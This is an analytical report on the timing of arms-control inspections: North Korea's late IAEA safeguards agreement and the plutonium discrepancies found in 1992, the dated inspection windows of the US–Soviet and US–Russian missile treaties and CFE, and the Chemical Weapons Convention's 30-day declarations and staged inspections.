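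The other NPT parties were poorly placed to single out North Korea for being late because many of them were late too. According to the 1990 draft, 51 parties lacked the required agreement. The treaty had 141 parties at the end of that year, according to VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019* (2019), so more than a third had missed the deadline or were still within their eighteen months. Most of these countries had nothing to inspect. William Waldegrave, a British minister, told parliament in June 1990 that North Korea was the only party with significant nuclear facilities and no agreement, as Hansard (1990) records. But the treaty set the same deadline for every state, so there was no formal reason to treat North Korea's case as urgent.

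The ban on nuclear supplies also had little effect, because North Korea mined its own uranium and had based its reactor on declassified British blueprints. The 1990 draft urged suppliers to favour countries with safeguards agreements when sharing civil nuclear technology, but this mattered little to North Korea, which was building its plants without help.

Pressure from individual governments may have counted for more. American and South Korean officials planned to have Japan use its talks on diplomatic relations to push for the safeguards agreement, according to a paper in the National Security Archive. After North Korea signed, the same governments worried that it would stall over ratification. In February 1992 senior American officials discussed which "nooses" they could tighten if it did (National Security Archive, 2017). South Korea had put off a summit and would probably also postpone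 a prime ministers' meeting due on 5 May if North Korea had not ratified by then, according to a US State Department paper from the following weeks. Some people in the IAEA still gave North Korea the benefit of the doubt.

North Korea brought the agreement into force on 10 April. These threats combined a near date with a stated consequence for missing it, which the NPT did not. It is hard to know how much they contributed, because North Korea had also just received concessions and its assembly might have approved the agreement anyway.

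### The inspections of 1992

After the agreement entered into force, North Korea sent its initial declaration on 4 May 1992, almost four weeks before the deadline, and inspectors began checking it the same month. The declaration listed the 5-megawatt reactor, a fuel fabrication plant, two much larger reactors under construction and what North Korea called a radiochemical laboratory. The laboratory was a nearly complete reprocessing plant, six storeys high and about as long as two football fields. Before the inspections, some American analysts had thought the building might be a synthetic fibre factory, and others had thought it was a decoy.

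North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium there in a single operation in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from the reactor. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), they found from July onwards that the plutonium did not have the characteristics expected from the declared fuel and its declared time in the reactor. It also did not match the waste, although both were supposed to come from the same operation.

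The agency concluded that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times and so had more plutonium than it admitted. The samples could not show whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms, the scale needed for a bomb. Brookings notes that some of North Korea's explanations for individual discrepancies made sense, but they did not change the finding that the declaration was wrong.

Nuclear waste could have settled the question, because it preserves a record of past reprocessing. In September 1992 the North Koreans allowed officials short visits to two sites. One had nothing to do with nuclear work. The other looked like a one-storey building under military control, but the IAEA later obtained information that it had an underground level that its officials had not seen. The agency asked to go back and to visit another suspected waste store nearby. American satellite photographs showed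 that someone had covered one facility with earth and planted trees over it.

North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the IAEA was using another country's intelligence. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's director general, asked for a special inspection. Paragraphs 73 and 77 of the model allow such inspections when a state's information is inadequate, but the agency must consult the state and, for extra locations, get its agreement. If the state objects, the Board can still call on it to act without delay. The agency had never tried to use this power against a state's objections.

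The Board backed Blix on 25 February and asked him to report within a month. Fischer gives the period as three months, but the agency's own report gives it as one. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. Withdrawal takes effect three months after notice. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach of its agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it was due to take effect, but had not opened the two sites.

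### Which work fell inside the gap

The agreement took effect six years and four months after accession. The NPT allowed eighteen months, so the agreement was four years and ten months late. The programme went through different stages during the permitted period and the delay.

| Period | Work at Yongbyon |
|---|---|
| Before accession, to December 1985 | Construction of the 5-megawatt reactor, from 1979 |
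| Grace period, December 1985 to June 1987 | Reactor starts up in 1986; work begins on a larger one |
| Overdue, June 1987 to April 1992 | Construction of the reprocessing plant, from about 1987; the declared separation of 1990 and further undeclared operations |

The dates are approximate, but the order of events is clear enough. The IAEA dates the reactor's start to 1986, while American talking points from 1991 put it in 1987. North Korea had decided to build the reactor before the treaty applied to it, and the reactor probably began operating during the time the treaty allowed. The plutonium work at the reprocessing plant must have come after the deadline, since North Korea had barely begun building the plant in June 1987.

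It is uncertain whether all this was a weapons programme from the start. The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* notes that some experts date the programme to the 1970s and others put it considerably later. According to Brookings, tests of powerful conventional explosives at Yongbyon in the late 1980s convinced the Bush administration that North Korea was working on a plutonium bomb. Those tests also fell in the overdue period, but a declaration of nuclear material would not have covered them.

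### Whether a prompt start would have prevented it

Iraq is the main reason for doubt. Its safeguards agreement entered into force on 29 February 1972, one day before the latest possible deadline for a founding party of the NPT, and inspectors visited its declared facilities for years. Iraq later started a secret weapons programme and left the material and equipment out of its declarations, and the inspectors had no right to search the country for them. The programme came to light only after the Gulf War of 1991.

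According to the Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, the IAEA could do little on its own to find undeclared plants and depended on governments for intelligence. The article attributes the failure in Iraq partly to Washington's unwillingness to share intelligence. An earlier inspection date would not have changed the outcome there.

North Korea's own conduct also supports this conclusion. Its 1992 declaration was incomplete, and it had no more reason to be honest in 1987. The Soviet-supplied research reactor is weaker evidence. It had been safeguarded since 1977 under an older agreement, yet in 1993 the IAEA still could not rule out that North Korea had secretly reprocessed some of its fuel.

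The IAEA was also a weaker inspectorate in 1987 than when it arrived in North Korea in 1992. After Iraq, Blix and his staff were determined not to be fooled again, and they put more effort into analysing samples. The United States started showing the IAEA satellite photographs of Yongbyon only at the end of 1992, and the Central Intelligence Agency resisted even then. Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, wondered whether the North Koreans had expected that merely letting inspectors in would satisfy everyone, as it might have under the safeguards of the 1980s.

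The NPT does not forbid reprocessing. If North Korea had declared the plant and accepted inspectors there, it could have separated plutonium legally, built up a stock and then given three months' notice of withdrawal. This is why some officials in Washington wanted the ban on reprocessing as well as the safeguards agreement.

Yongbyon, however, differed from Iraq's hidden sites because the United States had watched the reactor since its foundations were laid. North Korea could hardly have left it out of a declaration without being caught, provided that the United States was willing to disclose what it knew. Such an omission would have breached an agreement in force, and the Board could have taken the breach to the Security Council. With no agreement in force, North Korea was only late in concluding one, as were dozens of other countries.

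If North Korea had declared the reactor in July 1987, when it had been running for about a year, inspectors could have counted its fuel, sealed equipment and installed cameras. They could then have tracked the fuel rods as they left the core. Secret reprocessing would have been much harder, and any plutonium produced before the first visit would probably have been a small amount. Starting inspections promptly could have prevented much of the uncertainty about how much plutonium North Korea had, though it probably would not have ended the programme.

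By 1992 the inspectors had to reconstruct about six years of operation from samples, incomplete records and what North Korean officials told them. They lost another source of evidence in May 1994, when North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel so hastily that the inspectors could no longer work out its history. The Agreed Framework, the deal with the United States that froze the plants later that year, postponed the questions about past production, as the audit office of the US Congress pointed out (GAO 1998). In September 2000 the IAEA estimated that verifying the declaration of May 1992 would take three to four years with North Korea's full cooperation, but it was never able to do so.

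## Dated inspection windows in the US–Soviet and US–Russian missile treaties, 1988–2026

For their missile treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the inspection rules along with the limits on weapons and ratified both together, so they had very little left to agree on when a treaty entered into force. They counted the days to the first inspection from that date. The NPT, by contrast, left each state's inspection agreement to later talks, so North Korea could keep inspectors away from most of Yongbyon for years.

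Three treaties set dated windows for inspections. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) cut long-range missiles and bombers. New START set lower limits after START I expired.

| | INF Treaty | START I | New START |
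|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 8 December 1987 | 31 July 1991 | 8 April 2010 |
| Entry into force | 1 June 1988 | 5 December 1994 | 5 February 2011 |
| First data due | Day 30: 1 July 1988 | Day 30: 4 January 1995 | Day 45: 22 March 2011 |
| Inspections may begin | Day 30: 1 July 1988 | Day 85: 28 February 1995 | Day 60: 6 April 2011 |
| Baseline period ends | Day 90: 30 August 1988 | Day 205: 28 June 1995 | No separate baseline period |

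Articles IX and XI of the INF Treaty contain the dates (Reagan Library, 1987). A host that turned a team away after day 30 would have been in clear breach on a known date. The closing date also put pressure on the inspecting side, because a government that had not trained its teams by day 90 would have had to rely on the routine quota of 20 short-notice visits a year.

Under New START, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, starting 60 days after the treaty entered into force, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). The two countries had already inspected each other's forces for 15 years under START I, so they probably saw less need to check every site at once.

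### The first ninety days of the INF Treaty

On 1 June 1988 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev exchanged the instruments of ratification in Moscow, and the INF Treaty entered into force. The two governments had 30 days to exchange updated data but did so the same day. According to the US inspection agency's official history, hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists, the data included the number of missiles, launchers and pieces of support equipment at every site, with map coordinates, technical dimensions and a diagram of the area open to inspection. The United States declared 2,332 items at 31 sites and the Soviet Union 5,439 items at 130.

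The treaty's inspection protocol, also on the Federation of American Scientists site, required each side to name its people by day 1, with up to 200 on each of three lists: visiting inspectors, monitors who would live beside a missile factory, and aircrew. After receiving the names, the other side had 20 days to respond and 30 days to provide visas. The two sides also had to agree by day 30 on the characteristics of the inspectors' measuring and weighing equipment.

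The first American team flew from Frankfurt to Moscow on 1 July, day 30. Washington had sent the Soviet side the inspectors' names and arrival time 16 hours ahead, but not which site they would inspect, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First American Inspections*. The team leader, Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley, waited the minimum four hours after landing, then named an SS-20 missile base at Rechitsa, in Byelorussia. The Soviet side got the team there within the nine-hour limit. After a briefing by the base commander, the inspectors started at 4:01 a.m. local time and finished in about eight of the 24 hours allowed. Kelley and the Soviet escort leader then signed a report of what the team had counted.

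By 18 August, according to a Soviet official, American teams had made 108 inspections and Soviet teams had checked 26 of the 31 American sites. Both sides finished on 29 August, a day before the deadline. A Federation of American Scientists page lists a final total of 114 American inspections, nearly two a day, at 129 sites. The 130th site was the missile plant at Votkinsk, where American monitors were stationed permanently at the gates. Soviet teams made 31 inspections.

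US and Soviet inspectors recorded 7,681 items, 90 fewer than the governments had declared. The Soviet Union began destroying missiles on 22 July, which may explain the difference. Official counts of the Soviet sites vary slightly, and the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives 133. But the department and the agency's historian agree that inspectors visited every declared facility.

Meeting the 60-day window took a great deal of transport and staff. The US Air Force flew 54 missions from Frankfurt to Moscow in that time and another 31 from Japan to Ulan-Ude in Siberia, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Critical Logistical Infrastructure*. At times fewer than 15 of the agency's 120 people were at its headquarters in Washington.

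### START I and New START

The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* shows that the START I negotiators originally allowed baseline inspections from day 45 to day 165. The amended *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, also from the Federation of American Scientists, gives days 85 to 205. Through a standing commission that handled questions about carrying out the treaty, the parties moved the opening from 19 January 1995 to the end of February but kept the length at 120 days. Moving a fixed date therefore required both sides to agree.

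By 1995 Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had taken over the Soviet Union's obligations. In the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1995), General Gregory Govan, then head of the American inspection agency, listed 65 locations in those countries and 36 in the United States for baseline visits.

*A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (Willford, 1997) gives the official figures. American teams made 73 inspections between 1 March and 28 June 1995, and teams from the former Soviet states made 36. Washington and Moscow agreed to postpone one inspection because the site was close to the fighting in Chechnya. The teams completed all the others on time.

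The most serious dispute concerned a missile factory at Pavlohrad in Ukraine. Ukraine had declared that production there ended in 1992 and argued that American monitors had to leave by 31 May 1995. The United States believed it was entitled to a full year of monitoring. This disagreement over the end date did not stop the Americans from starting. They flew in more than 60 tonnes of equipment and supplies and began monitoring on 12 January, day 38. After talks that reached the two presidents, the United States agreed to leave on 31 May in return for periodic inspections of the plant and other concessions.

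New START also began on schedule. Russia and the United States completed their first data exchange on 22 March 2011, the last permitted day, according to SIPRI's *Nuclear Arms Control and Non-Proliferation*. The State Department's *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (2011) reports that inspections could begin on 6 April and that the first American team reached Russia a week later. By that autumn the Americans had made twelve inspections and the Russians eleven, according to the State Department.

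### Thirty countries under the CFE Treaty

A dated window can also work in a treaty with many parties. Twenty-two countries signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in November 1990 to limit tanks, artillery, aircraft and other equipment. The break-up of the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia later raised the number of parties to 30. The treaty's 120-day baseline period opened on 17 July 1992, the day the parties began applying the treaty, and American inspectors were at a Russian site two days later. Willford reports that the United States had made 44 inspections and received 23 by the end of the period.

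The parties could start that quickly because they applied the treaty provisionally. Inspectors had done nearly all of this work by the time the treaty formally entered into force on 9 November 1992, a few days before the baseline period ended. The American agency had also prepared by holding about 100 mock inspections in Western Europe and the former Warsaw Pact countries, starting in May 1991, before the real ones began.

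### Why the parties could keep to the dates

Settling the rules before ratification removed most of the opportunities to stall. The INF Treaty's inspection protocol was an integral part of the treaty, so the two legislatures approved the notice periods and access rules along with it. When a disagreement over how to check the missiles' declared dimensions came up in technical talks in the spring of 1988, the two foreign ministers resolved it on 11 and 12 May, about three weeks before entry into force. The START I protocol also limited a reluctant host's ability to cause delay by objecting to individual inspectors. A government could reject an inspector only over a criminal indictment or conviction, or an earlier expulsion from its territory.

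INF had only two parties, but seven other states had to open their territory to inspectors, and their consent also came early. Many American missiles were in Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany. Three days after the INF signing, these five countries signed an agreement to admit Soviet inspectors, according to the *Agreement regarding Inspections* (2017). The Soviet Union obtained similar assurances from East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

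The inspectors were also ready, but only just. The United States had no inspection agency when it signed the INF Treaty and created one in January 1988. By mid-March it had identified 200 inspectors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Setting Up An Agency*, and they trained with mock inspections in April and May. The agency's first director, General Roland Lajoie, had no time for a comprehensive training programme, so he chose experienced officers whose judgement he trusted. The Soviet Union trained its own teams and repaired living quarters at missile bases for its visitors. Both governments could draw on their armed forces for linguists, missile specialists and aircraft, which an international inspectorate that has to recruit from many countries could not easily do.

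Each party also inspected the other and hosted its inspectors. A government that blocked a visit could expect the other side to block one in return, and both wanted to see the other's forces. The NPT gives a state without nuclear weapons no comparable right to inspect anyone.

The small number of parties seems to have mattered less, given the CFE record, although most CFE countries belonged or had belonged to one of two alliances, which kept the negotiations manageable. A later case in Bosnia suggests that preparation mattered more. In January 1996, weeks after the peace agreement that ended the war, the Bosnian parties agreed to a 120-day baseline period starting on 1 March. They had five weeks to prepare but were not ready in time. Willford writes that the first inspections took place on 11 March and that, after a week of difficulties, the parties decided to treat them as training. The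 real inspections followed after more instruction and had covered 86 sites by the end of June. The parties had just been fighting each other, so inexperience was probably not the only cause of the difficulties.

### The years before the first day

Counting from entry into force leaves out most of the time these arrangements took. The first INF inspectors set out almost seven months after the treaty was signed. The wait after signature was a year for New START, twenty months for CFE, and three years and seven months for START I, which had already taken nine years of intermittent negotiation (*Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

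The START I delay came mainly from the collapse of the Soviet Union, which left its nuclear weapons in four countries. The treaty could not enter into force until Ukraine joined the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons, which it did in late 1994. Like the NPT's deadline, a dated inspection window does not limit delay before ratification.

But the parties could prepare for inspections before the main treaty was in force, and they did so for both START I and New START. On the day they signed START I, they also signed an agreement to exchange lists of inspectors early. Another agreement committed them to show each other their missiles and bombers within 240 days, and teams attended these exhibitions between September 1991 and February 1992, while the Soviet Union was breaking up. The United States held five rounds of mock inspections before START I took effect and invited the other four countries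 to watch a large one in North Dakota. For New START, the parties exchanged site lists and diagrams in May 2010, a month after signing, according to Defence IQ's *Arms Control and International Security New START*.

### What a start date could not secure

The baseline inspections covered only the sites that each side had declared. After the INF baseline, Lajoie said that this was "not an anytime/anywhere regime". START I added visits to suspect sites, but only to places on an agreed list and only after the original baseline period. Governments relied on satellites and other intelligence to look for undeclared missiles, which are large and have visible bases and launchers. Inspectors could be reasonably confident of a complete count partly because missiles are hard to hide. The same timetable would give less assurance about something easier to hide.

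The dates also did not guarantee that inspections would last. INF inspections ended on 31 May 2001, as the treaty provided. By then, the United States had conducted 851 and the Soviet Union and its successors had conducted 540. The treaty lapsed in August 2019, after the United States withdrew over Russian non-compliance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). START I expired in December 2009, and sixteen months passed before New START inspectors arrived in Russia.

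New START inspections stopped in March 2020, when the two governments suspended travel because of Covid-19. The treaty had set the first day on which inspections could begin, but no deadline for resuming them after a pause. In February 2021 Russia and the United States extended the treaty for five years (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *New START Fact Sheet*), although inspections had not resumed. Russia barred American inspectors from its sites in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

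The United States responded by withholding its own data updates and notifications and suspending inspections, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Reciprocity, which had helped inspections start on time, now gave each side a reason not to resume them. Later in 2023 Washington offered to discuss a successor treaty without preconditions, and Russia reportedly declined. New START expired in February 2026, almost six years after its last inspection, with no successor in force.

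## The Chemical Weapons Convention: declarations in 30 days, inspections in stages

Like the missile treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention had its inspection rules settled before any state ratified it, but it has far more members. The rules are in its Verification Annex, which is an integral part of the treaty, so a state accepts them when it joins. The convention bans chemical weapons outright. It also covers civilian chemical plants, because many chemicals used in weapons have ordinary industrial uses. Each party has 30 days to declare everything the convention covers. Inspectors then go to weapons sites almost at once, but the treaty delayed inspections of ordinary chemical plants for three years.

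### Four years to prepare

Negotiators in Geneva adopted the text on 3 September 1992, and it opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, according to OPCW (1997). Under the entry-into-force formula, the convention could not take effect before 13 January 1995. Ratification took longer, and the convention took effect on 29 April 1997. Counting back 180 days puts the 65th ratification, which triggered entry into force, on 31 October 1996. In mid-April 1997, 162 states had signed but only 74 had ratified, according to SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997).

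The wait before the treaty took effect gave signatories time to build an inspectorate. They paid for a Preparatory Commission to set up the new organisation, and Article VIII of the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1993) credits those payments against members' later dues. The IAEA, by contrast, had no model agreement ready when the NPT took effect.

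The 180 days also gave governments time to prepare their declarations. From 31 October 1996 they could work out that these would be due on 29 May 1997, so states that had already ratified had 210 days. States that ratified later in the period had less time. The United States deposited its ratification on 25 April 1997, which left it 34 days.

The OPCW started inspections quickly. By the end of 1997, eight months after the convention took effect, it had finished or begun 125 inspections in 22 countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC Parties Hold 2nd Conference; Membership Reaches 106 States*.

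### What a state owes within 30 days

A state must name its National Authority, the government office that will deal with the OPCW, by the day the convention takes effect for it. It then has 30 days to submit its declarations. The OPCW's *Article III* sets out the declarations that concern weapons.

| Subject | What the state must declare |
|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Whether it has any; their exact location, quantity and inventory; transfers since 1 January 1946; a general plan for destroying them |
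| Old and abandoned weapons | Any on its territory, and any it has left on another state's territory |
| Weapons production facilities | Any it has had since 1 January 1946; how it will close them; a general plan for destroying them |
| Other facilities | Laboratories and test sites used since 1946 mainly to develop chemical weapons |
| Riot control agents | The name and structure of each chemical it holds |

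This is a large task for a state with weapons. The full text published by the OPCW requires it to give map coordinates and a site diagram for each store, and to list each type of munition by calibre, number and weight of fill. A state that cannot fully document its transfers of weapons between 1946 and 1970 may declare what it knows and explain the gaps. A state may also leave out weapons it buried before 1977, if they are still buried, and weapons it dumped at sea before 1985.

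Article VI requires a separate declaration about the chemical industry, also within 30 days. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and their close precursors, which have few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 contains key precursors with more commercial uses, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that have served in weapons but that industry uses in large quantities. The declaration also covers "other chemical production facilities", which are plants that make large amounts of organic chemicals not on any of the lists.

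Edward Tanzman of Argonne National Laboratory and the law professor Barry Kellman expected industry to account for most of what states declare. Their Beijing seminar paper, *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2000), shows that the required detail decreases from one schedule to the next. For a Schedule 2 site, the government must report how much of each chemical the site made or used, and the initial declaration covers the previous three calendar years. For a Schedule 3 site, it mainly reports the name, location and main activities. For other plants, it lists production only in broad ranges.

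Most of this information belongs to private companies. A government has to find the plants, send the companies forms and have the legal power to make them answer. It can hardly do all that in a month, so the 30-day deadline is realistic only if it has done the work before the convention takes effect for it. A state with no weapons and no chemical industry has much less to do, and its initial declaration may be the only one it makes.

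### Angola's timetable

In May 2013, Angola was one of six states that had neither signed nor joined the convention, according to IDSA (2013). It deposited its instrument of accession on 16 September 2015. The convention took effect for Angola on 16 October, and Angola had to submit its declarations by 15 November, 60 days after the deposit.

The later dates would have mattered only if Angola had the relevant facilities, but they show how the rules fit together.

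| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 September 2015 | Angola deposits its instrument |
| 16 October 2015 | The convention takes effect for Angola; it must name its National Authority |
| 15 November 2015 | Declarations on weapons and industry are due |
| 14 January to 13 February 2016 | First inspection of any weapons production facility |
| 13 April 2016 | Detailed inspection agreements for weapons sites and Schedule 1 facilities are due |
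| 15 November 2016 | Last day for a first inspection of any Schedule 2 site declared on the due date |

A state that joined the NPT on the same day and began safeguards talks immediately would have had until 16 March 2017 to bring its agreement into force. By then, every date in Angola's timetable under the Chemical Weapons Convention would have passed.

A state must start destroying its most dangerous chemical weapons within two years of the convention taking effect for it, but the original deadline for finishing was 29 April 2007 for every state. A state that joined in 2003 therefore had about four years to finish, while the founding members had ten. A state that joins after 2007 must destroy its weapons "as soon as possible", and the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, sets the order of destruction and the verification procedures. In Syria's case, in 2013, the Council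 also shortened the time for declarations and first inspections.

### When inspectors arrive

A state must declare its existing facilities in every category by the same deadline, but the first inspections are spread over several years. Days in the table are counted from the date the convention takes effect for the state.

| Category | First inspection |
|---|---|
| Weapons stocks | Access immediately after the declaration |
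| Weapons production facilities | Between day 90 and day 120 |
| Schedule 1 facilities | Promptly after the declaration |
| Schedule 2 sites | As soon as possible, preferably by 29 April 2000; within one year for sites declared after that |
| Schedule 3 sites | Article VI gives no date |
| Other chemical plants | From 29 April 2000, the start of the convention's fourth year |

**Weapons stocks.** By the time it declares its weapons, a state must have secured its storage sites and stopped removing anything from them except to destroy it. Inspectors then check the declaration "promptly". They can count everything at a site or only particular buildings or types of weapon. They can also seal the site during the count and tag munitions for later sampling. Verification continues until the site is empty. The United States destroyed the last declared stocks in July 2023, according to OPCW (2025),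 more than eleven years after the latest extended deadline the treaty allowed, so the deadlines for starting inspections evidently did not depend on those for finishing destruction.

**Production facilities.** A state must immediately stop all work at a chemical weapons factory except the work of closing it, and has 90 days to disable it, for example by disconnecting equipment and blocking pipes. OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification* places the first inspection in the 30 days after that, so that inspectors can confirm the closure. Article V also requires the state to give access immediately after the declaration. The 30-day window therefore seems to set when the formal check happens, and the state has no right to keep inspectors out before then.

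**Schedule 1 facilities.** A state may keep up to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Provisions for Verification Measures Pursuant to Articles IV, V and VI*, its facilities receive a first inspection "promptly", the word the annex also uses for weapons stocks. For a new facility, the state must declare it at least 180 days before operations begin and have an inspection agreement in place by the time they do. These requirements are much firmer than the IAEA's 1971 rule for new nuclear plants.

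**Schedule 2 sites.** The three-year target is a preference, according to the wording reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*. The one-year limit for sites declared later is firm. Small users must declare but do not receive routine inspections, because the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold. For the most sensitive chemicals on the list, a site must declare above 1 kilogram and is open to inspection above 10 kilograms.

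**Schedule 3 sites and other plants.** Article VI requires "on-site verification" at Schedule 3 sites and "eventual on-site verification" at other chemical plants. *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the start date for the other plants. The OPCW picks these plants at random, weighted by region and by what it knows about them, and gives five days' notice. An inspection lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

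A quota also limits the combined number of inspections at Schedule 3 sites and other plants. In one year a state can receive three inspections plus 5 per cent of the number of sites it has declared in the two groups, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 sites can therefore receive eight, and any country with 340 or more can receive 20. In a country with 1,000 sites, inspectors would visit each plant on average no more than once every 50 years.

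### Why industry came later

The treaty gives no reason for the staging, but its provisions suggest several. A government can move a store of shells overnight, so an early count is important. Commercial plants are harder to move, and most have nothing to do with weapons. The OPCW also had limited staff, and the annex required it to prioritize initial inspections of Schedule 2 sites in its industry work during the first three years.

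Companies also had confidential information to protect. Article VI requires the OPCW to avoid undue intrusion into permitted chemical activities, and SIPRI describes the whole system as an attempt to balance confidence in compliance against the protection of industrial information. Starting with fewer sites let inspectors and companies find out whether inspections could be done without exposing that information. Before inspections of other plants began, the OPCW's Director-General had to report to the member states on the experience with Schedules 2 and 3.

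The next stage, inspections of other plants, would begin in the fourth year unless the annual conference of members decided otherwise in the third. The conference settles matters of substance by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote, so a minority opposed to the inspections could probably not have stopped them. In 1967, Euratom's members had resisted this kind of default in favour of inspection.

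The first year's inspections followed the intended order. Most were at weapons sites and Schedule 1 facilities, and inspectors had visited only a few Schedule 2 sites by December 1997, according to the Acronym Institute. In 2024, by contrast, 200 of the 229 inspections were at industrial sites, including 137 at the other chemical plants, which had been last in the intended order.

The three-year delay before inspections of other chemical plants ran only once, from April 1997. It gave the OPCW time to grow and the founding members' industries time to adjust. A state that joined in 2015 got no such delay, so these plants could be randomly selected for inspection as soon as it had declared them. Later joiners had a wait only for Schedule 2 sites, of up to a year.

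Challenge inspections partly covered the gap. Any party may request one at any location in another party's territory, including a plant not yet due for routine visits. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. But a government has to be willing to accuse another openly, and no party requested a challenge inspection in 2024.

### Late declarations in 1997 and the American delay

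Many founding members missed the deadline of 29 May 1997, although the rest of the system depended on it. By the end of November, 70 of 102 parties had submitted initial declarations, and a considerable number of those were incomplete. A month later, the count was 73 of 106. In 1998, the Arms Control Association reported that 78 of 108 parties had submitted declarations, nearly half of them late. Only about forty governments had therefore declared on time, though a few of the newest members may not have reached their due date yet.

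Most routine inspections could not begin without a declaration, because the OPCW chose its sites from the declared lists. A state that sent nothing would be in breach of the convention but would receive no routine visits to its chemical industry. Governments also declare their imports and exports of scheduled chemicals by country, so the OPCW can compare a seller's figures with a buyer's. Tanzman and Kellman argue that if many declarations are late or wrong, evidence of a serious violation could be "lost in the noise".

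States that failed to submit a declaration most often lacked a national law to carry out the treaty, according to the OPCW's review of its first years. The United States had the same problem. It submitted a version of its declaration in May 1997, and OPCW inspectors were soon monitoring three US Army sites continuously. But it did not declare its private industry until 2000, about three years late, because the Senate had approved the treaty without a law that required companies to report. Congress passed such a law in October 1998, and the Commerce Department published its detailed rules only at the end of December 1999.

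Inspectors could therefore check the US government's weapons years before they could make routine visits to American chemical companies. The delay used up essentially the whole introductory period for industry. The United States had ratified before its own law was ready, and 30 days was far too short to finish it. Money and expertise were clearly not the main obstacles, since the country had plenty of both.

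### How the backlog shrank

| Date | Parties | Initial declarations received | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of November 1997 | 102 | 70 | 69% |
| End of December 1997 | 106 | 73 | 69% |
| 1998 | 108 | 78 | 72% |
| End of 1999 | Not stated | Not stated | Just over 70% |
| End of 2002 | 147 with declarations due | 142 | 97% |
| May 2013 | 188 | 180 | 96% |
| End of 2024 | 193 | All but Tonga's, for industry | Over 99% |

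The share of initial declarations that were missing hardly changed for two years. Membership was growing, so the number missing may have risen. The OPCW tried publicity first. In June 1998 the Executive Council asked for a list of the parties that had submitted nothing or only part of what the Convention required, and the Director-General circulated it to all members that November as *Status of Initial Declarations and Notifications* (1998). More than a year later, almost 30 per cent of initial declarations were still missing.

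In 2000 the OPCW started a project to help late states prepare their declarations, and by the end of 2002 only five were outstanding. The timing suggests that helping these states worked better than embarrassing them had. Some governments would probably have finished anyway as their laws came into effect, so the project probably doesn't explain all of the progress. Eight declarations were missing in 2013, which suggests that some new members were still joining before their declarations were ready.

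Tonga's industry declaration was already the only one outstanding at the end of 2023 (OPCW, 2024), and it was still missing a year later. In its *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025), OPCW promises to keep working with Tonga.

States also have to report on their industry every year, and they are less punctual about this. For activities in 2023, 88 states had something to declare and 68 (77 per cent) met the deadline. Half of the other 20 were no more than 30 days late. The number of late states had peaked at 48 for the 2003 declarations. In November 2007 the Executive Council called for timely submission and asked governments to warn the OPCW in advance of any difficulty. The number of late states did not fall much until the declarations for 2013, so the appeal seems to have had little immediate effect. The number reached a low of eight for 2018,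 then jumped to 28 for 2019. The 2019 declarations were due in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting government offices.

### Why the delays were shorter than under the NPT

In 1990, twenty years after the NPT took effect, more than a third of its parties had no safeguards agreement in force. Under the chemical convention, the share of initial declarations still missing fell to about 3 per cent in less than six years. Many of the late states under both treaties had little or nothing to inspect, so the gap is probably due to the treaties' different procedures rather than to what the states were hiding.

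The main difference is that a state can make its chemical declaration alone, without first negotiating an agreement with the inspectorate or taking one through parliament after ratifying the treaty. The convention also provides for agreements on detailed procedures at individual facilities, but the first inspection can take place before these are complete. Inspectors use that visit partly to work on the facility agreement. The rules allow 180 days to complete it for weapons sites and Schedule 1 facilities, and 90 days after the first inspection for Schedule 2 sites.

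The annex also provides for failed talks. If a Schedule 2 site has no facility agreement and inspectors ask to see parts of it beyond the declared plant, "managed access" rules apply, which let the host protect sensitive information while inspectors do their work. If a state and the Executive Council cannot agree on how to verify the destruction of a weapons factory, inspectors stay on site and monitor it continuously. A government that prolongs the dispute therefore faces more inspection in the meantime, whereas under the NPT a government that prolonged its safeguards talks faced no inspections while they continued.

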